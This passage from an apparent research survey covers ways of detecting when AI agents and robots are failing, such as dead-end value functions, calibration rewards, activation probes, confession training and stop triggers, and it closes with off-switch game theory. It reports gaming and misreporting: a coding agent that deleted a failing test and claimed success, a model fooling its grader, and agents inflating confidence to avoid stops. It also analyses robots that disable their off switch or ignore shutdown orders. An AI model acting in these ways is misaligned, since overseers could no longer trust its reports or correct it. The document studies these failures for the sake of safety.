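Here λ sets the size of the penalty. In Cart-Pole, a simulation in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary agent typically had 4,000–5,000 catastrophes. The better agents with intrinsic fear had a few hundred over millions of steps.

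Other agents with intrinsic fear did badly when k was small. Their danger networks gave a probability above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to recover. Even a network that learned the labels perfectly would have had this problem, because the labels also started too late. Lipton and colleagues increased k to 20. But if k is too large, every state counts as dangerous. This happened early in training, when whole runs lasted fewer than 20 steps.

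Choosing k therefore requires a rough idea of how long before a catastrophe the task is lost. The agents also trained on catastrophes they had experienced many times. Intrinsic fear has no labels for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and Lipton and colleagues did not test it on a new kind of catastrophe.

### A value function for dead-ends

Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues avoided choosing k in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) by training a second value function, which limits how often an exploring agent takes dangerous actions. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) adapted the idea to hospital records. Its second value function, Q_D, uses a reward of −1 for reaching a bad final state, such as death, and 0 for everything else. Rewards are not discounted, so a certain death is worth −1 however far away it is. With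 a discount factor γ of 0.99, a death 50 steps away would be worth only −0.61.

If Q_D is exact, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome after action a, assuming the best possible choices from then on. In a dead-end, Q_D is −1 for every action. The method limits how often a policy π may choose an action:

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

For example, if an action leads to a dead-end 80% of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

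Q_D assumes that all later play is perfect, so it can stay near 0 after an agent has passed its own point of no return. In one analysed game, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, so an exact Q_D would have given no warning at move 100.

In the medical study, researchers trained networks on the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The full set covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. One network estimated Q_D and another estimated the best achievable chance of recovery. The system raised a red flag when both networks' median estimates across 25 treatment options fell below their thresholds. In theory, a dead-end has a Q_D of −1, but the researchers found that a Q_D threshold of −0.25 worked best. A red flag therefore doesn't show that a patient was beyond saving, and the researchers warn doctors not to read it that way.

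On patients held out from training, the flags raised few false alarms but missed most deaths until late. Two days before death, the system identified 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag lasting more than eight hours at some point, compared with 0.5% of survivors. According to the study, overestimated values make the networks miss dead-ends.

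Researchers can't restart a patient from an earlier hour the way Shen and colleagues restarted their coding agent, so they can't measure when each patient's true chance of survival reached zero. The study also covered only sepsis and did not test the networks on another hospital's records.

A network also needs enough examples of dead-ends. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) trained agents on a puzzle called Spanner, in which they must collect enough spanners to tighten a set of nuts. Agents trained with either of two actor-critic algorithms failed on puzzles with more spanners or nuts than they had trained on. When the researchers calculated the policy's values exactly during training, which is possible only for small problems, the dead-ends got the correct values and the agent solved every test puzzle. They concluded that the actor-critic algorithms had probably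 sampled too few dead-ends.

### Lower values for untried actions

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made the hospital method more cautious in two ways. The first was *conservative Q-learning*, which adds a penalty to the training loss. A common form is

$$\beta\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{data}})\Big]$$

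where a_data is the recorded action and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first term lowers the values of all actions, especially the highest, and the second raises the value of the recorded action. The overall effect is to lower the values of treatments that doctors didn't give in that state. This counteracts Q-learning's tendency to favour untried actions whose values are too high.

The penalty applies only in recorded states. If the data include no state with a cup on the floor, nothing directly lowers the value of that state. Its value drops only if the network generalizes from the lower values of untried actions in recorded states.

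The second change was to predict a distribution of outcomes instead of an average, and to base the flags on the mean of the worst part of that distribution, such as the worst 10%. This can show a serious risk that would not be visible in an average. Killian and colleagues tested each change on records of patients with sepsis. The table shows how well the flags separated patients who died from survivors.

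| | AUROC without the penalty | AUROC with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Distribution of outcomes | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Either change alone produced most of the improvement. The new system also raised its flags about 10 hours earlier on average. But the lead was similar for patients who survived, so part of it may come from flagging all patients more readily. The AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on one threshold, although it gives a flag in the last hour the same weight as one a day earlier. The system was tested on new patients, but only on ones with the same disease.

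### Several critics with the same mistake

Another way to lower values in unfamiliar states is to train an *ensemble*, a group of critics that start from different random weights. Their estimates tend to be similar where they have plenty of data and to differ elsewhere, so the agent can subtract a multiple of the spread from the average. If three critics give an unfamiliar state values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so subtracting twice the standard deviation gives a cautious estimate of 0.3.

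This fails when the critics make the same mistake. Suppose each critic's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error in the average of K critics then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With ρ at 0.8, ten critics reduce the variance by only 18%, and a thousand reduce it by just under 20%. As ρ rises, the critics also disagree less, so there is less disagreement to subtract.

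Critics often share training data, a network design and the same limited observations. If the camera can't see inside the robot's gripper, every critic may output 0.95 even when the gripper is empty. Independently trained Go programs made the same error about rings as KataGo, so an ensemble of them might not have flagged the error either.

Repeated self-assessments by one language model have a similar problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model assess the same answer several times and averaged its stated confidence. The average was only modestly more accurate than a single assessment, because the assessments mostly agreed.

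### When caution hides the danger

Lowering every uncertain value can create false alarms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) argues that an earlier safety method treats some safe states as dead-ends because the agent has explored them too little. Too much caution can also make the estimates more alike, so it is harder to tell where the danger begins.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) measured this flattening in critics that predict the cost of entering hazards. A more cautious critic predicts a higher cost. The paper compared a standard critic, a conservative one and its own, which is most cautious where it is uncertain and the predicted cost is already high. It checked each critic's map of costs against the true map in CarGoal2, a simulation in which a car drives past hazards to a goal.

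| | Standard | Conservative | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the slope of the cost map | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Average cost per run | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| Average reward per run | 7.54 | 8.65 | 8.84 |

The conservative critic had the most accurate contrast between safe and unsafe areas overall, but the least accurate slope, which an agent uses to decide which way to steer. It still led to better driving than the standard critic in CarGoal2, but with a simulated robot arm it led to lower rewards and higher costs.

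The uncertainty-weighted critic usually gave a good balance of reward and cost, although the results varied widely between runs. In one of the other driving tasks, the conservative critic had a lower average cost. The benchmarks did not include any kinds of hazard that were absent from training.

An alarm also works less well when caution raises every estimate of risk by about the same amount. When a prompt told GPT to look for bugs, its stated confidence similarly dropped for both good and bad patches.

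### A critic that reacts to the contradiction

Language models trained with PPO also have a critic. At every token (a word or part of a word), the critic estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics and examined the critic's output during its solutions. The output fell when the model reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that had led to it. It also fell when the model started guessing or used up its token budget with little progress. It rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that had produced the conclusion.

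Wu and colleagues attribute the delay to the critic's training target, which is the chance of a correct final answer rather than the correctness of each step. That can't fully explain it, because an accurate estimate of that chance should fall as soon as a mistake makes a correct answer less likely.

The model may often correct such mistakes, so that the true value barely falls until it fails to correct one. Or the critic may not recognize a mistake until the text exposes it. Restarting the model before and after each mistake would distinguish these explanations, but Wu and colleagues present only two example solutions and no restarts. The second explanation is more plausible, because Li, Yan and colleagues found that critics' outputs varied too little where the true value changed sharply.

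### Rewards for accurate confidence

A language model can also learn to state its confidence more accurately. Ordinary training on questions with checkable answers rewards a correct guess as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues subtracted the squared error of the model's stated confidence q from the reward:

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

Here Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right.

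| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

If p is the chance of being right, the average reward for stating q is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model therefore earns the most by stating its confidence honestly, with q = p. That reward is p², which increases with p, so the model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer just to be certain that it is wrong. If only the confidence were scored, a wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn a perfect score.

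Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its calibration error fell to 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, while its accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, including mathematics and science, the calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.46. The training helped with unfamiliar failures, but an error of 0.21 is still large.

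The model also wrote more to assess its uncertainty, averaging 249 tokens per question compared with 92. Without the written assessment, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Wu and colleagues trained a model with a similar reward on mathematics alone, then tested it on very hard mathematics problems and on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. They compared the trained model's stated confidence with the original model's and with a PPO critic's output at the end of the answer.

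| | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, facts | Calibration error, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| PPO critic | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Some of the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones carried over to factual questions, but calibration carried over much less, especially for the critic. These models got only 3–6% of these questions right, so they were still far too confident. A stop trigger could use the ranking, but it would need a new threshold for each kind of task.

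Both studies scored confidence in a finished answer. Hathidara applied the same kind of reward to the confidence an agent states at every step, using the outcome of the whole attempt as Y. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, this training reduced an agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate.

But the agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and its confidence reflected this from the first step. It had more difficulty telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, though agents in another environment, TextWorld, showed some early ability to do so. An agent that starts with low confidence on a hard task can avoid a bad attempt, but on an easier task its confidence may stay high after the attempt has gone wrong.

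### Reading failure from activations

Researchers can also ignore a model's stated confidence and train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts success or failure from the model's internal activations. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compared probes with models' own judgements of whether proposed answers to planning problems were valid. The probes were right 66% of the time and the models' judgements 50%. The probes also often failed on some kinds of problem, which suggests that the models' activations did not always encode the right answer in a form that a probe could detect.

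*Claim Laundering* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent's last step took effect. In the difficult cases, the written record included a claim of success, and the models tended to rely on it over the state of the environment. Probes separated steps that took effect from steps that failed with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79, which was 0.16 to 0.24 higher than the models' own scores. Probes trained on synthetic examples did worse, so the paper recommends training probes on labelled states from the agent they will monitor.

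Probes can also predict failure before anything visible goes wrong. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded three small language models as they played a crafting game and shopped on a simulated website. In the first round, a classifier that used only visible behaviour, such as error messages and output length, was barely better than chance. A probe in that round was usually at least as accurate as the classifier was two or three rounds later. For one model on the shopping site, the probe became informative only after two rounds.

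Ruan and colleagues tested the probes on tasks held out from training, but in the same two environments. Their accuracy scores also pool different tasks, so an early signal may mainly reflect how hard the task is, as it did for Hathidara's agent.

Other tests suggest that probes don't transfer easily. Damani and colleagues trained a probe on their HotpotQA model after the model had gone through ordinary training. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.55 on HotpotQA to 0.53 on the other question sets, and its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.38. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) studies predictions of success made before a model starts its answer, and reports that the signal becomes harder to read when the model reasons for longer.

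Training can also change how an internal signal relates to success. Before Hathidara's training, the certainty of the model's word choices predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did. After training in TextWorld and the shopping environment, the model was most certain of its words on steps in failed attempts. A monitor that still treated certainty as a sign of success would have done worse than chance.

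The robot failure detector from Podolinsky and colleagues also predicts which type of failure is coming, so that the robot can choose a suitable correction. It learns from failures labelled with their time and a type from a fixed list. Types outside the list have no label of their own, and the detector's weak results on new real-robot tasks suggest that even familiar types can be hard to predict.

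### Training models to confess

Better estimates don't help if a model doesn't report them to its user. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to solve this by having the model write a *confession* after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a failure.

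In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the required number after each sentence, although the sentences' actual lengths didn't match. In its confession, the model admitted that the counts were wrong.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on new tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all its answers, including those where it broke no instruction. If it had broken instructions in half its answers, it would have left about 9% of those failures unconfessed.

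In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its main answers, but its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly all its failures. Apparently, admitting the trick was an easier way to earn the confession reward than inventing a convincing excuse.

Almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confession training might therefore have exposed the coding agent that removed a failing test and reported the conversion as complete, but it would probably not have helped with the agent that pushed its work to the wrong repository, because that agent believed it had finished. The confession also comes after the answer, too late to warn anyone during the task.

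Honesty about failure may not survive further training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) compared models from repeated training runs and found that models with similar ability could differ in how readily they admitted failed attempts. These differences could emerge late in reinforcement learning, even between runs that shared their earlier training. A developer would therefore have to test again whether each new version admits its failures.

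Training a model to admit one kind of failure can also lead it to admit very different kinds. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work that trained models to admit factual mistakes in answers to simple questions. In adversarial tests, the models also admitted to hidden objectives. But a model can report an objective that researchers wrote into its instructions without detecting an error, whereas the agent with the wrong repository first had to discover that it had failed.

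## What happens when low confidence is the signal to stop?

A *stop trigger* is a rule that halts an agent, hands its task to a person or starts a fallback when a signal crosses a threshold. One signal that is easy to obtain is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. Where to set the threshold depends on what success and failure are worth.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that success brings a gain G, failure does harm H, and stopping is worth nothing either way. An agent whose chance of success is p should continue if its average result is positive:

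$$pG - (1-p)H > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{H}{G+H}$$

If an agent saves $10 of office work by paying a bill correctly and loses $90 by paying the wrong account, the loss H is nine times the gain G, and the confidence threshold for paying is 0.9. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow, who in 1970 weighed the harm from a classifier's errors against the harm from refusing to classify.

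Stopping often has a value, A, which changes the threshold to (H + A)/(G + H). If a person can take over and the result, minus the cost of their time, is worth 0.5G, the threshold in the example rises to 0.95. If stopping does damage, as when a car halts on a motorway, A is negative. If A is −2G, the threshold falls to 0.7.

The rule works only if p is the agent's true chance. Suppose an agent states 0.95 but succeeds 22% of the time, as Gemini 3 Pro did on the bugs in SWE-bench Pro. With H = 9G, the agent passes the threshold and appears to gain 0.5G per attempt. Its actual average is

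$$0.22\,G - 0.78 \times 9G = -6.8\,G$$

### Failures that get through

Kaddour and colleagues tested three coding models, which failed 72% of the time on average, or on 720 of every 1,000 tasks. If a trigger stopped every attempt rated below 0.7, it would miss 518 of those failures after an ordinary review, because the models rated 72% of their failed attempts at 0.7 or higher. After a review that searched for bugs, that share was 45%, and the trigger would miss 324.

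| | No trigger | Ordinary review | Bug search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that pass | 720 | 518 | 324 |
| Failures as a share of all runs that pass | 72% | 65% | 54% |
| Total value if H = G | −440G | −238G | −44G |
| Total value if H = 9G | −6,200G | −4,382G | −2,636G |

The totals in the table rest on the assumption that the trigger never stops any of the 280 successes, which favors the trigger. Even so, every total is negative, while not using the agents at all would score zero.

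Claude Opus 5.5, a better agent, fixes 89% of the bugs in the easier SWE-bench Verified, or 890 in 1,000. If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good (H = 9G), an agent with that success rate would have a total of −100G without a trigger. A trigger that let through 72% of the failures and all of the successes would raise the total to +177G. If it also stopped 28% of the successes, the total would be −72G, so almost all of the benefit depends on telling failures from successes.

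### Why a different threshold may not help

If confidence is unrelated to the outcome, a rule that stops runs with low confidence will stop the same share of successes as of failures. Changing the threshold then changes how many runs continue, but not the success rate among them. The best policy is either to let every run continue or to stop them all, and neither requires a confidence estimate.

The models' AUROCs after an ordinary review were between 0.51 and 0.58, close to this case. The next table shows how much discrimination a trigger would need. It again uses 280 successes and 720 failures with H = 9G, and assumes the estimates for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width.

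| AUROC | Successes stopped in order to stop 80% of failures | Runs that pass at the best threshold | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | None | 0 |
| 0.58 | 71% | Practically none | About 0 |
| 0.85 | 27% | 22 successes, 1.4 failures | +9G |
| 0.94 | 9% | 104 successes, 4.1 failures | +67G |

Because failures are so costly, the best trigger stops most of the successes even at an AUROC of 0.94.

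Even a high AUROC may mostly reflect which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a confidence signal that tracks difficulty can help someone choose which tasks to attempt or which model to use, but doesn't help them tell whether a run in progress has gone wrong.

### Stopping after the task is lost

Suppose a failing run does its harm evenly over 50 steps, and the agent can no longer succeed after step 20. A trigger that fires at step 15 prevents 70% of the harm, and the agent may still complete the task by changing course. A trigger that fires at step 45 prevents 10% of the harm and comes too late for the agent to complete the task.

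A late stop can still help. It would have prevented the dragging after the Cruise collision. For a coding agent, it saves computing time and may spare a user a false report.

An agent whose confidence falls only when it sees signs of trouble may stay confident throughout a failed run. In 7 of the 47 failed runs that Shen and colleagues measured, no error message or failing test appeared after the agent's first edit.

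Noticing an error doesn't guarantee that an agent will fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Most of the records contained evidence that could have prompted the agents to stop. The agents detected an error in about a third of the runs, but they never removed the faulty information or decision they were working from.

Li and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a long web search and trying again if its final confidence is low. In their tests, this worked better than intervening partway. The approach suits a search because a failed attempt mostly wastes time, but it doesn't suit a robot that may break something before it finishes.

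### Accurate warnings that lowered success

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested what happens when an agent gets an accurate warning and carries on. They trained a small language model as a separate critic to predict failure from an agent's steps. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks held out from training. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. Agents had 15 actions per task and received at most three interventions.

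The researchers tried both kinds of intervention, each with and without recalibrating the critic. The table compares success without intervention to success with the best of these four versions. It covers HotpotQA's questions, ALFWorld's household tasks, and GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

| Agent | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
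| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Interventions rescue some failing runs but disrupt others that would have succeeded. Let f be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

$$\Delta = f\,r - (1-f)\,d$$

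which is positive only if f > d/(r + d). An agent that usually succeeds has few failures to rescue and many successes to ruin.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring these rates on about 50 tasks before switching interventions on. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B, f was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. These rates give a threshold of 82% and a predicted gain of 4.5 percentage points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points.

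The 56% is a rough estimate because so few pilot runs succeeded, but with the other two rates unchanged, d would have to exceed 97% to reverse the conclusion. The researchers tested the pilot's prediction only on the benchmark it came from, and they warn against applying the pilot's rates to other kinds of task.

Changing the critic's threshold did not solve the problem. With Qwen on HotpotQA, success was 3 to 14 points lower than without intervention at all six thresholds tested, from 0.4 to 0.9. At the original threshold of 0.6, the agent succeeded 51% of the time in this test. Intervening equally often at random steps gave 49%, so most of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself.

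Nearly all the harmful interventions came in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After such an interruption, the agent often abandoned a correct answer, started an unnecessary search and triggered further interventions. The researchers suggest blocking interventions during those steps.

They also estimated that a perfect critic, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail, could gain 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would gain 7 to 11 points.

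The critic's AUROC may overstate how well it detects that a run is going wrong. Its 1,372 test samples came from only 21 tasks, so the score may partly reflect differences in task difficulty or agent ability. The interventions were also simple, and a more specific correction might disrupt fewer runs. But making the warning more detailed helped Qwen only slightly and lowered MiniMax's success rate from 37% to 25%.

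### Stopping, or handing over to a person

Stopping alone can't turn a failing run into a success, so r is 0 and the success rate can only fall. The benefit of stopping is the harm it prevents, which this formula doesn't include.

Handing tasks to a person can raise overall success even if the trigger is poor. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with 280 successes, suppose that a person completes 90% of the tasks they receive. With an AUROC of 0.58, a trigger that catches 80% of the failures hands over 775 tasks and raises overall success from 28% to 78%. With an AUROC of 0.94, it hands over 600 tasks and success is 80%. The weaker estimate lowers success by only about two percentage points but gives people 175 more tasks, and people handle most of the tasks in either case. These figures assume that every handover comes early enough for a person to save the task.

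*READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test business agents before deployment, treats human review as part of the system being tested. It models how well reviewers handle the cases an agent passes to them, instead of counting each handover as an abstention.

### Where confidence works as a trigger

In *selective prediction*, a system may decline to answer. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A system can often reduce its risk by answering fewer questions, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage.

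In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small Qwen model checked its own answers to science questions. When it answered only the 80% of questions it was most confident about, its error rate was 27%, compared with 37% when the confidence score was the average probability of the answer's words. With a 10% limit on errors, it could answer 46% of the questions instead of about 1%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same check reduced errors only from 44% to 40%, and a simpler score did better.

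*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets the confidence threshold using questions with known answers. For each candidate threshold, it calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted answers, then chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping that limit within the target. For example, if 4 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the 95% limit is about 9%, which would satisfy a target of 10%. This guarantee applies only to new questions that resemble those used to set the threshold.

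Robots can use a similar method to decide when to ask for help. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, had a language model list possible next steps and assign each a probability. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, the model may list both. To decide which options to take seriously, the researchers used 400 scenarios with known correct steps. They recorded the probability that the model gave each correct step and found a cut-off that most of these probabilities exceeded. In a new scenario x, the robot keeps every option y whose probability is above the cut-off:

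$$C(x) = \{\,y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1-\hat q\,\}, \qquad P(y_{\text{correct}} \in C(x)) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Here f̂ is the model's probability, 1 − q̂ is the cut-off and ε is the error rate that the user will accept. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. With a target success rate of 75%, the robot asked for help in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps, and it completed 74% of tasks. When it never asked for help, it completed 38%.

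The guarantee doesn't require good confidence estimates. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, whose probabilities favoured certain answer letters, the planner still met its target in a set of kitchen tasks, but it asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also reports that robots ask too often when their scores are uninformative, and ask less when the scores are better grounded.

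Timing is easier here because the robot asks before it acts. However, the guarantee covers only the choice of step, not its execution. In the kitchen, the original planner and its helper chose correctly 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly and that new scenarios resemble those used to set the threshold. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold from complete task attempts, so that failures of execution count too.

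Telling agents to quit when they lack confidence can help even without a numerical threshold. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models this explicit instruction in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03.

Asking agents for more detailed reports of their uncertainty can lower their task success. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average task success across five benchmarks and five models was 28.6% with the simplest reporting method and 27.0% with the most detailed.

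Signals from inside a model can support early stops when they discriminate well. For two of the small models that Ruan and colleagues tested on a crafting game, a probe reached AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 in the first round. For one model on the shopping site, the AUROC was 0.59 in the first round and 0.90 in the third. Stopping earlier saves more computation, but the signal may not be reliable yet, so Ruan and colleagues searched for the best stopping points for each model and task.

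Any of these signals can become unreliable if developers train an agent against it. An agent that gets less reward when low confidence triggers a stop may learn to state higher confidence. Similarly, a legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) learned to score near 0.99 on a flawed measure of quality while almost all its answers were wrong.

### An agent that can bypass the stop

All these triggers depend on the agent being unable to override them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would choose to leave its off switch working. In their model, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure of the value, U, of its planned action, and U may be negative. The robot can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

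A rational human who knows U allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Without the human, the robot would either act or switch itself off, whichever looked better. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The robot's expected gain from letting the human decide is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the human's decision then gives it useful information.

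Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once is worth −0.2 on average, so the robot's best choice without the human is to switch itself off, which is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6, so the incentive to wait is 0.6. If the robot wrongly puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99, then by its own estimate acting is worth 0.97 and waiting 0.99, and the incentive shrinks to 0.02.

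The overconfident robot would still wait for a human who never made mistakes if waiting didn't reduce its payoff. But if waiting reduced its payoff by 0.05, it would act at once and lose 0.2 on average, while the accurate robot would still wait. Human error has a similar effect. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, the accurate robot waits as long as e is below 43%, while the overconfident one stops waiting once e exceeds 2%.

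Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows the action, π′ is the rate at which that chance rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more incentive to defer when it is uncertain about U and when the human's decision responds strongly to U. Confidence that the action is good, or that it is bad, usually reduces this incentive. A robot that is certain of U will defer only to a perfectly rational human.

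Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct". They also warn against making agents as uncertain as possible, because an agent that knows too little about what people want can't propose useful actions. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

Later work extended the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. But even an uncertain robot may disable the switch if it can learn about U from another source, then learn what it needs and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses this limit, which Hadfield-Menell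 and colleagues had already noted.

In the original game, the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. The same calculation applies when the robot is uncertain whether an action will work, but only if the human knows more than the robot does. A human who reads a confident but false report of success may not know more.

### When the robot's model is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what its owner wants. The robot should always obey if its owner always gives the best order, but if the owner makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model can do better by sometimes disobeying.

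The result can reverse when the robot's model is incomplete. For example, a robot whose model leaves out noise may ignore an order to take a quieter route because it sees no reason for the order. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made robots obey more, but they still did better than robots that always obeyed.

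Milli and colleagues therefore propose a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many of them its own model would have led it to obey if each had been the first order it received. A robot with a good model that uses their method of inference should nearly always obey a first order. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

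Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that errors elsewhere in the system can defeat such a test. Suppose a robot mistakes two actions, one good and one bad, for the same action. It sees its owner choose that action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then carries out the bad one.

Carey also constructed a game in which a programming error removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown order. One action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function has a sign error, so it values the bad outcome at +54. A faulty robot takes the risky action even if the human orders it to shut down. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. The human can't make up for that with any strategy, because the most the human can gain in a game is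 2.

If programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that ignores the order. The average result rises to 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid situations where the shutdown order works, the average becomes negative again. Carey also tried giving the robot a reward for shutting down equal to the reward it expected from continuing. This worked when avoiding shutdown slightly reduced the robot's reward, but failed when avoiding it increased the reward even slightly.

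An overestimated chance of success is a less drastic error than a reversed reward, but it has the same effect on an agent that decides for itself whether to stop. In both cases, the agent expects little benefit from a correction when it most needs one. Carey argues for a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the robot's other beliefs were wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and Carey leaves open how to build such a robot.

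## What can trigger a stop without the agent's own estimate?

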